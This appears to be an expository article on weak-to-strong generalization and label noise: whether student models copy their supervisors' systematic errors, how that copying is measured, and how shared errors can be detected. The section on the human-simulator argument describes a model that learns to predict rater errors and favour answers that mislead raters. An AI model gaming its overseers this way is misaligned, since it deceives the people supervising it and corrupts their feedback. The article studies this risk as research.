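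The experiment with pairs of rubrics kept the requests and the student fixed while changing the labels, and found a small effect on sycophancy. It used one base model and counted how often each student agreed inappropriately. Repeating it with several base models, and recording which requests they all got wrong under each rubric, would measure how many of their shared errors came from the judge.

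## Whether strong students copy the mistakes of weak supervisors

Before it is trained on a supervisor's labels, a student can sometimes correctly answer questions that the supervisor labels wrongly. Training may teach it the wrong answers. But the student may instead learn from the labels what the task is and keep giving the right answers. In that case, students of the same supervisor would share fewer of its errors than the log-loss calculation suggests.

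Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about future models writing things that nobody can check, such as a million lines of very complicated code. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small language model to supervise a large one.

### Measuring what the student gains

The experiment has three steps. The team first fine-tunes a small model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This model is the supervisor, and its predictions on the other half are the weak labels. The team then fine-tunes a large model on the weak labels alone. Finally, it fine-tunes another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate how well the student could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered is

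PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of ImageNet photographs right. The student was a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. A classifier trained on the student's features reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on true labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%.

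Two students with the same PGR can copy different numbers of their supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, its student answers 800 correctly, and a student trained on true labels answers 900 correctly, so the PGR is 50%. All of the student's 200 errors could be among the supervisor's 300. The student would then repeat two thirds of the supervisor's errors and add none, and the two models would agree on 900 questions. If the student's errors were instead independent of the supervisor's, it would repeat only 60 of the 300 and make 140 new ones, and the two would agree on 620 questions.

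How often the two models agree can therefore reveal copying. Let *a*₁ be the supervisor's accuracy, *a*₂ the student's and *g* the share of questions on which they agree. With two possible answers, the share of questions that both get wrong is

½(*g* − *a*₁ + 1 − *a*₂).

This gives 20% in the first case and 6% in the second.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. They tested these models on 22 language datasets converted into questions with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on the preference labels that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. Students did better than their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the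 smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size.

The students did worst on the preference labels, where they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "true" labels in this task are the raters' own choices, so a student that learned to prefer confident wrong answers because raters did would count as having recovered part of the gap. These figures therefore don't measure whether students overcome the raters' errors.

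### Evidence of copying

Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. This can only happen if they share errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 75% of questions and its student gives the same answer on 85%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes.

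Changes in the students' accuracy during training also suggest copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first *epoch*, a single pass through the training data. Memorising repeated examples often makes models less accurate on new ones, but the student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning something general about how its supervisor answers.

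Encouragingly, the students learned the task before they picked up the supervisor's errors, probably because pretraining had already taught them most of the task. A network trained from scratch may learn a common systematic error as early as it learns the task.

A developer could take advantage of this by stopping training at the right moment, but would need true labels to identify that moment. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which also contain the supervisor's errors. On the preference labels, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 points.

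Weak labels can mislead a large model even when it isn't fine-tuned on them. When the team put a few labelled examples in the prompt instead, models did worse with a weak model's labels than with true ones.

### Why larger students seemed to copy less

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model should be better able to learn the errors, and its training did not reward it for departing from the labels. On ImageNet, by contrast, larger classifiers had tended to repeat more of the recorded errors, although those errors came from people rather than from a weaker model.

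Part of the finding that larger students copied fewer errors follows from how the team measured copying. When a question has two possible answers and the supervisor gives the wrong one, the student either repeats it or is right. Copying fewer errors then means answering more of these questions correctly, which a more capable model should do. A student could also give the wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, without having learned anything from the supervisor.

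A fairer measure counts only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the same student gets right after training on true labels. Goel and colleagues report this for 12 pairs of smaller, openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. On these questions, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1%. Some of those errors would probably have happened anyway, because two training runs on true labels also differ a little, so 28.1% somewhat overestimates the effect of the weak labels.

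Several students of one supervisor might all repeat the same 28% of its errors, and comparing the students would then reveal none of those errors. Each student might instead repeat a different 28%, and most of the errors would then show up as disagreements. The average is the same in both cases. Copying guarantees shared errors only when students copy nearly all of them. For example, if five students each repeat 90% of a supervisor's errors, all five must have at least half of those errors in common.

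In chess, where a position allows many moves, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but their PGR fell, meaning they achieved a smaller share of the improvement they were capable of. So a student may copy few of its supervisor's errors and still learn poorly from it, perhaps because it makes different errors.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other models when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier studies of training one model on another's answers had found a similar difficulty, even for students with enough capacity to fit those answers. On this explanation, the large students failed to copy the errors because they hadn't seen enough examples to learn when a small model goes wrong, not because they recognised the errors.

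### A loss that protects the student's own answers

The team's most successful way of reducing copying was an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on the supervisor's label and partly on its own current answer. For a question with two answers, let *w* be the probability that the supervisor gives to answer 1, and *h* the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains towards the target

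(1 − *α*)·*w* + *α*·*h*.

The weight *α* rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold for rounding the student's answers is adjusted for each batch so that half of them count as 1, which suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer.

Suppose the right answer is 0, but the supervisor gives answer 1 a probability of 70%. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the student towards 70%. If the student favours 0 and *α* is 0.75, the new target for answer 1 is 17.5%, so training still favours the right answer. But if the student favours 1, the target is 92.5%, and the loss reinforces the error more strongly than the weak label alone would. The method can therefore preserve the student's knowledge but can't correct a mistake they both make.

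With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer errors. In a few cases, they agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. With the loss, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR instead of 15, which also suggests that the students learned fewer of the supervisor's errors.

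The loss was slightly harmful for smaller students, whose own answers were less worth preserving. Its rounding rule also works only on tasks with few possible answers. No method the team tried worked in every setting, and several common remedies for label noise did little. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Adding random errors to the labels made the supervisor harder to imitate early in training but brought no lasting improvement.

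### Different errors at the same rate

Burns and colleagues then controlled the supervisors' errors. The first experiment used SciQ, a collection of science questions, and simple classifiers called *linear probes*. A linear probe takes another model's internal activations as its features and learns a weight for each. The students could use all of the supervisors' features and more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly by giving the additional features a weight of zero.

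The team trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and had them label 13,000 more. For comparison, it made a second set of labels by flipping true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. It made a third set by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features.

| Errors in the labels | Could the student predict them? | Student's accuracy |
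|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's, using some of the student's features | Yes | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Random, equally frequent | No | Much higher than the labels' |
| A supervisor's, plus random errors | Only the supervisor's | Close to the supervisor's before the random errors |

The third case shows the difference between the two kinds of error most clearly, because the labels contained both and the same student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's. The students in the first case still didn't match their supervisors perfectly, probably because they had limited data and training slightly penalised large weights.

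In a second experiment, the team returned to fine-tuning language models and compared six sets of labels, all with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak model. For each of the other five, the team flipped true labels in a different way: at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where a strong model trained on true labels was least certain, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between the sets.

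The students' accuracy often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but tended to improve first and decline later when the errors came from a weak model. The students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, presumably because length is easy to detect and the rule has no exceptions. A weak model's errors depend on what that model failed to understand, which is harder for another model to predict.

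The last experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's answer to each prompt, with a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match every weak label by repeating the answer in the prompt. Average PGR was 0.002, down from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, down from about 0.8. Results with the loss varied so much between tasks that the 0.046 average isn't clearly different from zero, though the loss did help on several of them.

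The confidence loss probably failed because the students learned to repeat the prompt early, while *α* was still small. Once a student does this, its own answer matches the supervisor's, and the loss reinforces it. The students could still do the tasks themselves, but nothing in their training required them to. An assistant that raters reward for agreeing with users can learn a similar shortcut, since the user's opinion is also in the prompt.

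Weak supervisors often make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so one might train the student only on easy ones. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, using correct labels to isolate the effect of difficulty. Students trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Removing unreliable labels keeps the student from learning their errors, but doesn't necessarily teach it to answer hard questions.

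### The human-simulator argument

These experiments bear on an older argument about capable models and human supervisors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano et al., 2022), named for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, describes two rules a model could learn from human answers. It could learn to say what is true, as far as it can tell, or to predict what a human would say, which would make it a *human simulator*. The two rules give the same answers wherever people are right, but where people are wrong in a predictable way, only the human simulator fits the labels.

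Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues that raters' errors are regular, predictable and simple to describe, so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would predict high scores for answers that mislead raters. He believes the result would be fatal if such a system were powerful and pursued those scores without limit.

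The simulator's advantage grows with the number of labels. Suppose 5% of human labels are wrong in a way that a simulator predicts perfectly. A student that always favours the true answer does best by giving it a probability of 95%, for an average log loss of 0.29 bits per label. The simulator's loss is zero, so it is ahead by 29 bits after 100 labels and by about 2,900 after 10,000. If training selected the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and its errors, it would select the simulator once this lead exceeded the extra bits needed to describe how people answer.

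A model without pretraining would have to learn a lot about human beliefs and habits to imitate human errors. A model pretrained on human writing can already predict much of what people say, so learning to give those predictions as its answers may take little additional training. Pretraining could therefore make it easier both to answer correctly and to imitate people who answer incorrectly.

A student can also copy errors without simulating anybody. The name-finding programs only had to learn to label the second team in a fixture list as a place. A simulator would also make mistakes that its labels never contained. If the annotators knew nothing about cricket, a simulator trained only on baseball articles would still predict their confusion about cricket scores. Making the supervisor's mistakes on a new subject is therefore stronger evidence that a student is a simulator than copying a few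 known patterns.

One reply to the simulator argument is that developers train a pretrained model on a limited number of examples and then stop, so training doesn't search all possible rules for the one that best fits the labels. Larger students copied fewer errors, which supports this reply because the simulator argument suggests that copying should become easier as models grow. The early rise in accuracy also supports it, since students learned the true answers before the supervisor's mistakes.

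Networks can learn the right classes even when most labels are wrong, if the errors are scattered. The argument here concerns predictable errors. In the SciQ experiment, students removed the scattered errors but kept the predictable ones.

Burns and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from their results. Their large models had learned to predict human writing but had no special training in predicting small models, so they may find it much easier to predict what a person would say than what a particular small model would say. Future students may also have more practice at predicting people. In the experiment that put the weak label in the prompt, imitation was trivially easy and the gain almost disappeared.

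The team gives a second reason its results may be too optimistic. Pretraining text contains human discussions of many of the tasks, so the students had often seen good answers. A system that knows more than any person may know things nobody has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because the student had never seen class labels before and still did better than its supervisor.

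The size trend is therefore only weak evidence against the human-simulator argument. It shows that capability alone doesn't make a student copy every supervisor, but the students were poorly prepared to imitate this kind of supervisor. A closer test would use human supervisors whose mistakes a researcher can check, and Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models.

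### The errors that a student can represent

Mathematical work since 2024 has made the role of imitation more exact. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict a number. Let *E*₁ be the supervisor's average squared error, *E*₂ the student's, and *M* the *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Under certain assumptions,

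*E*₂ ≤ *E*₁ − *M*.

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the student's misfit, which is how far its predictions are from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that fits all of the supervisor's labels exactly has a misfit of zero and the same error as its supervisor.

In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much their predictions differ. The points the student can reach form a *convex* set, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Training takes the student to the point in this set closest to the supervisor. The truth also lies in the set. If the angle at the student's point between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student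 closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been at the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

This explains the SciQ results. A supervisor that uses some of the student's features lies within the student's set, so the misfit is close to zero and the student gains almost nothing. Random errors lie mostly outside the set because no combination of features predicts them, so they produce a large misfit and a large gain.

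The convexity assumption holds when developers train only a linear layer on top of a fixed network, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the log loss. It also weakens the assumption by letting the student combine several models, but this adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

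A developer can calculate misfit without true labels, but the guarantee requires that the student be able to represent the truth, at least approximately. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that misfit can mislead when the student can't. It describes two situations with the same weak labels and the same students, and therefore the same misfit. In one, training a student on the first supervisor's labels reduces the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25. In the other, it increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25. Only the true labels differ between the situations, so a developer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited unlabelled data.

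Li and Cai also find that the most accurate supervisor may be the wrong one for a student to learn from. They summarise earlier theory showing that a student inherits its supervisor's errors in the features the two models share, while errors elsewhere weaken. For example, suppose supervisor A has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, and supervisor B has an error of 2, all of which the student can represent. If the student can also represent the truth, it ends up with an error of 1 after learning from A and 2 after learning from B.

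Comparing several supervisors shows how they differ from one another but not what representable error they share. Suppose three thermometers read 21, 22 and 23 degrees. The room could be at 22 degrees, with the readings scattered around the true temperature, or at 17, with every reading four to six degrees too high. The readings are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which is true. Li and Cai prove the general result for supervisors' labels and show that the shared error can change which supervisor a student should trust most.

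These results cover only students whose predictions change linearly with the labels, such as a linear layer trained on top of a fixed network. The predictions of a language model don't change linearly with the labels when the whole model is trained, so the theory gives a reason to expect the same behaviour in that case but doesn't prove it.

### Supervisors that rely on misleading clues

A common cause of systematic error is a *spurious correlation*, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Photographs of cows often show pasture and those of camels often show desert, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. It then has trouble with the few cows photographed on sand.

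Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied whether a stronger student overcomes this. They varied the share of minority examples in two places: the labelled data that the supervisor learned from (*s*) and the unlabelled data that it labelled for the student (*u*). In the simplest version of their theory, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. On a test with equal numbers of both groups, the errors are then proportional to

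supervisor: *p* + (½ − *s*)²·*D*

student: 1 + (*u* − *s*)²·*D*.

Here *D* measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is. Suppose *p* is 2, *D* is 20 and 40% of the supervisor's examples are from the minority group. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. If 40% of the student's examples are also from the minority group, the student's error is 1.0. If only 10% are, the student's error is 2.8, and it does worse than the supervisor however many labels it receives.

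A mismatch can also do harm when the student's data is more balanced than the supervisor's. The team tested pairs of image models on four datasets, including one in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced photographs, students did better than it if their own photographs were just as unbalanced, but the gain shrank as the students' photographs became more balanced. Balancing the data is a common remedy for spurious correlations, but here it gave the supervisor more photographs of the kind it was worst prepared to label.

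Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time on only the examples where it was most confident. They also replaced the log loss with the *generalised cross-entropy* (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is now the probability that the student gives to the weak label and *q* lies between 0 and 1. If the student gives the label a probability of 1%, the log loss is 4.6, but the new loss with *q* = 0.7 is 1.4. A wrong label that the student strongly doubts therefore has less influence. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird photographs, average accuracy for the group with the worst results rose by 21% in relative terms.

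Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language models without success, but they hadn't combined it with this selection of confident examples. Liu's comparisons suggest the selection matters at least as much as the loss. Like the auxiliary confidence loss, the method relies on the student's own predictions, so it should fail where the student confidently makes the same mistake as its supervisor.

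The theory also assumes that the supervisor learned from labels that were right on average, and that its mistakes come from having too few examples of some groups. The formulas don't cover the harder case of a supervisor trained on labels from annotators who called every cow in the desert a camel.

### Supervisors that resemble their students

If students learn most from supervisors that make different mistakes, students less similar to their supervisors before training should gain more. Goel and colleagues tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, using the confidence loss. Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85. Much of this arose because a supervisor's accuracy was related to both its similarity to the student and how much the student had left to learn. When the team controlled for the gap in accuracy, the correlation weakened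 to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

A correlation of that size accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain. It also doesn't prove that similarity limits learning, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% afterwards, while their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Students trained on true labels reached 86.3%, so training on weak labels closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisors and these students. But the students trained on weak labels also learned things from their supervisors that the students trained on true labels did not learn. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. A student that correctly answered every question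 that either of the other two models got right would have reached 89.2%.

Some imitation is therefore useful, and a method that prevented all of it would lose these answers. But a student has to follow some labels and reject others without information about which are right. Choosing a supervisor unlike the student helps, but this may become harder as models improve, because the more accurate models among the 130 in Goel's comparison also made more similar mistakes.

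### How far the results apply to current models

None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026. Burns and colleagues worked with the GPT-4 family in 2023, Goel and colleagues with models of at most 9 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues with image classifiers. The specific PGR values probably don't carry over to newer models, since they varied greatly across tasks and model sizes even within one study.

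The difference between random and predictable errors is likely to hold for current models. It follows from how the loss works, and it appeared in both linear probes and fine-tuned language models. A newer student may need more or fewer labels to learn a given error, but if it can predict the error and trains for long enough, copying the error still lowers its loss.

It is much less certain that larger students still copy less. Current models have learned more, which should help them avoid copying wrong labels. They may also be better at predicting the labels their supervisors give, including weak models, because language models have written a growing share of web text. These changes have opposite effects on copying, and an experiment from 2023 can't show which is stronger today.

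Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models trained on weak labels but didn't use those models to train an assistant, which they list as an open question. A reward model that had copied only a few of its supervisor's errors could judge ordinary responses accurately, but an assistant trained with it might still find responses that the reward model overrates because of those errors.

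## How errors shared by every student can be found and reduced

Developers who suspect that all of a supervisor's students share an error can't find it by analysing the labels, however cleverly, unless they add something that the labels don't contain.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose doctors have labelled every scan that shows a certain faint shadow as "tumour". The shadows might be tumours, or they might be harmless scars that the doctors all learned to mistake for tumours at medical school. The hospitals would hold the same scans with the same labels in either case.

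A procedure that uses only the scans and the labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, however many students it trains and however it compares them. If it reports an error with probability *a*, it raises a false alarm in the first world with probability *a* and misses the error in the second with probability 1 − *a*. These probabilities add up to one, so the procedure distinguishes the two worlds no better than a coin toss would.

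A biopsy would tell the two worlds apart. A textbook on how scars look might too, or a good reason to believe that doctors rarely make this kind of mistake. Every method that can tell them apart relies on extra information or an extra assumption, and it fails when that information or assumption is wrong.

Preferences are even harder to check, because no biopsy can show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a program that is given a person's behaviour in every possible situation and tries to infer the person's goals. They describe the person by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The program is given only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

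Any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns preferences into choices. A rater who always picks the more confident answer may want confidence and choose well, may want the truth and mistake confidence for it, or may even want hesitant answers and choose wrongly every time.

The last explanation is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. If planner p and reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses every reward before acting on it, and the two reversals add almost nothing to the program. The simplest explanations also include one in which the person wants exactly what they do, and one in which the person wants nothing. A realistic explanation has to describe actual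 human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably longer than the useless ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this rather than prove it. The result also assumes a programming language in which the reversals are short.

They conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. One is that a rater's choice after learning the facts counts for more than their choice before. Without it, we would have no basis for calling a vote for the confident wrong answer a mistake.

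### When the labels reveal their own error rate

Statisticians call an error rate *identifiable* if two different values of it could never produce the same data. Nobody needs to know the rate of symmetric noise, because a student can ignore the errors and still learn the best classifier (*Label Noise*, 2024).

Even when label errors depend only on the true class, the labels alone may not be enough to determine the best answer. Suppose doctors label 45% of one kind of scan "tumour". If they make no mistakes, the best answer is "no tumour". But if they miss a fifth of all tumours and never raise a false alarm, about 56% of these scans show a tumour, and the best answer is "tumour". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) studies this problem in general for noise that doesn't depend on the particular input.

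One way to measure shared label errors is to use *anchor points*, inputs whose true class is certain. If surgeons have confirmed a tumour in some patients and doctors labelled only 80% of those patients' scans "tumour", they missed a fifth of the tumours. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) notes that anchor points make class-dependent error rates identifiable. The estimate helps only if the doctors miss other tumours equally often, which isn't true when their mistake is about one kind of shadow.

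Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when label errors can depend on the input in any way, no method can guarantee a classifier with extra error below a fixed multiple of the average noise rate. Ordinary training already achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind. Doing better requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

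Several methods make such assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar inputs have similar error rates. This rules out many error patterns, but both worlds satisfy it, because within each world all the scans with a shadow have the same error rate. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) adds a confidence score for every label. The score would be high in both worlds if it came from doctors who were sure of what they had learned at medical school.

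Collecting several labels for each input looks more promising. According to *InstanT* (2023), three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates for an input, provided each label is *informative*, meaning it still distinguishes between the possible classes. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) derives that 2*C* − 1 labels per example are required for *C* classes, which is three for two classes and 19 for ten.

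A two-class example with invented numbers shows why three labels can be enough. Suppose three raters make mistakes independently, at rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ that are the same for both classes. If the first two disagree on a share *d*₁₂ of inputs, then

1 − 2*d*₁₂ = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

The other two pairs of raters give similar equations, making three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the first two raters disagree on 18% of inputs and each disagrees with the third on 26%, the error rates are 10%, 10% and 20%. The equations also have a second solution, in which the raters are wrong 90%, 90% and 80% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of reversed solution for preferences. Ruling it out requires assuming that the raters are right more often than wrong.

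Suppose all three raters also tend to give the same wrong answer on the same tenth of the inputs, and depart from that wrong answer as often as they depart from the right answer elsewhere. Their real error rates rise to 18%, 18% and 26%, but they disagree as often as before, so the calculation still gives 10%, 10% and 20%. If raters always label huskies in snow "wolf", *InstanT*'s condition fails as well, because the label is the same whether the animal is a husky or a wolf.

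### Checking a random sample

The most direct remedy is to draw examples at random and have someone with better information relabel them. If a share *r* of the labels is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 50 checks find no error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
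| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

A team can learn about as much from auditing 300 answers in a dataset of ten million labels as in one of ten thousand. But if an error affects 1% of answers, the audit will find only about three cases, which may look like ordinary slips rather than a pattern. A team that already suspects errors in a particular dialect or kind of photograph can learn much more by checking 50 examples of it.

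Checking a random sample of labels also puts bounds on the error rate of the whole collection. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined collections of labels that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. In BEGIN, a collection of chatbot replies, experts rejected 34 of 160 randomly drawn labels, or 21.2%. From this the researchers calculated, with a 95% confidence interval, that at least 15.8% of the labels in the whole collection were wrong.

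Even that estimate may be too low. The experts reviewed only the roughly 55 labels that an ensemble of language models disputed, and the team accepted the other 105 without review. If one in ten of those was also wrong, the true error rate in the sample was about 28%.

The five students trained on photographs with wrong night-time labels disagree about 1,850 of 10,000 photographs. An expert who checks only those will correct 185 of the 1,000 night-time errors and miss the 815 that the students all agree on. An alert expert may notice that the majority was wrong on nearly every disputed night-time photograph and start checking the undisputed ones. But if the students had learned the night-time pattern without exceptions, no night-time photographs would be disputed. Checking 300 of the unanimous answers as well would add only 16% to the expert's work and would almost certainly reveal the error.

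The accuracy of an audit depends on the people doing it. An auditor who overlooks nine out of ten errors of some kind will measure a 10% error rate as 1%, however many examples they check. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found problems with the paid workers who had confirmed label errors in the benchmark study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. When they first tried the same procedure, some workers spent too little time to have read the text. They then added four safeguards and had new workers judge the same examples. The number of confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541 among the film reviews and from 732 to 510 among the Amazon reviews.

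Agreement between the workers on the film reviews rose from 0.131 to 0.464, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they were more careful, though careful workers can still share a misconception. Nahum's experts saw neither the original label nor the models' answer, so neither could sway them.

### Models that learned from other sources

A model can sometimes replace the auditor if it learned about the subject from something other than the labels. Confident learning usually lacks this advantage because its model learns from the same labels it checks.

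In 2022, Chong and colleagues took language models pretrained on general text and fine-tuned them on the task's labels. They then ranked held-out examples by log loss, so that the labels to which the model assigned the lowest probability came first. Pretraining gave the models information from outside the task's labels, but they had still learned from the noisy labels.

Testing the ranking required realistic errors with known locations. One test used sentence pairs that five people had labelled, with 5% of the final labels replaced by the answer of someone who had disagreed. Another used tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech, with the experts' labels replaced by the majority vote of paid workers. The workers differed from the experts on 20% of the words, often in systematic ways.

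They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. The area is 1 if every wrong label ranks ahead of every correct one, and roughly equals the share of labels that are wrong if the order is random.

| | Scattered dissenting labels | Majority votes of paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Confident learning with a small network | 0.17 | 0.41 |
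| Three pretrained models combined | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The pretrained models were far better at finding scattered errors but only slightly better at finding errors that most workers had made. Adding confident learning changed little, so the gain came from the models rather than the ranking method. On the tweets, the fine-tuned models scored 89.3% against the workers' test labels and 82.0% against the experts'. Chong and colleagues conclude that such models "quickly drift" towards systematic errors when trained on labels that contain them.

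Nahum and colleagues avoided this weakness by not training the models on the labels. They gave four language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, four wordings of the task description and averaged the probabilities of their answers. When the ensemble's answer differed from the recorded label, two experts decided the correct label.

| Collection | Labels disputed by the models | Labels rejected by the experts |
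|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

On PAWS, the experts sided with the original label in nearly three quarters of the disputes, so a developer shouldn't replace every disputed label. The models were more reliable when confident. In disputes where they gave their answer a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Correcting or removing training labels that confident models disputed improved a classifier's performance by up to 4%.

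The corrections also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 rose from third of nine to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on the collections' own labels, fell from second to eighth, as one would expect if it had learned the label errors. But the comparison favours language models, because every label the experts changed became the one the ensemble had given. Where the ensemble made the same error as the original labels, the error remained and the ensemble's answer still counted as correct.

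This method assumes that the models' errors differ from the raters' errors. An ensemble of the language models in Törnberg's tests would probably have given many of the same wrong labels as the hate-speech collections, because those models were biased against African American English too. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model may also reproduce a public dataset's labels because it memorized them during pretraining.

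### Tracing a known mistake back to its labels

Sometimes a team already knows that its model makes a certain mistake and wants to find the labels behind it. *Influence functions* estimate how the loss on one test example would change if a given training example counted for a little more. Retraining the model once for every training example would give the exact answer but would take far too long. The full approximation uses the curvature of the loss, which is also expensive to compute for a large network. Jain and colleagues leave out the curvature and use only the network's last layer, which reduces the calculation to

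influence ≈ −*g*(test) · *g*(train).

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers giving how much the loss on that example changes as each weight changes. Learning the training label also helps with the test example if the two gradients point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, the influence is positive and the training label makes the model worse on the test example. When the test answer is known to be correct, such a training label may be wrong.

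The team tested this on a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, the corpus with the mislabelled football clubs. They put the old error back into 20 of the 105 training articles about football and gave random labels to the names in 100 other articles. They used ten correctly labelled football articles as test examples. Influence functions found the articles with mislabelled clubs much sooner than rankings based on the model's loss, but were slightly worse at finding the random errors, which a high loss already reveals.

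The method can also single out a few words in a long text. Paid workers had marked the treatments that patients received in a collection of medical abstracts, inconsistently including the dose. Medical experts had labelled the test abstracts and left doses out. Jain and colleagues looked at doses that the model wrongly marked as part of a treatment, and checked whether the most influential training examples on each side showed the workers' inconsistency. They did in 97.9% of cases when influence was calculated for single words, and in 35.4% when it was calculated for whole abstracts.

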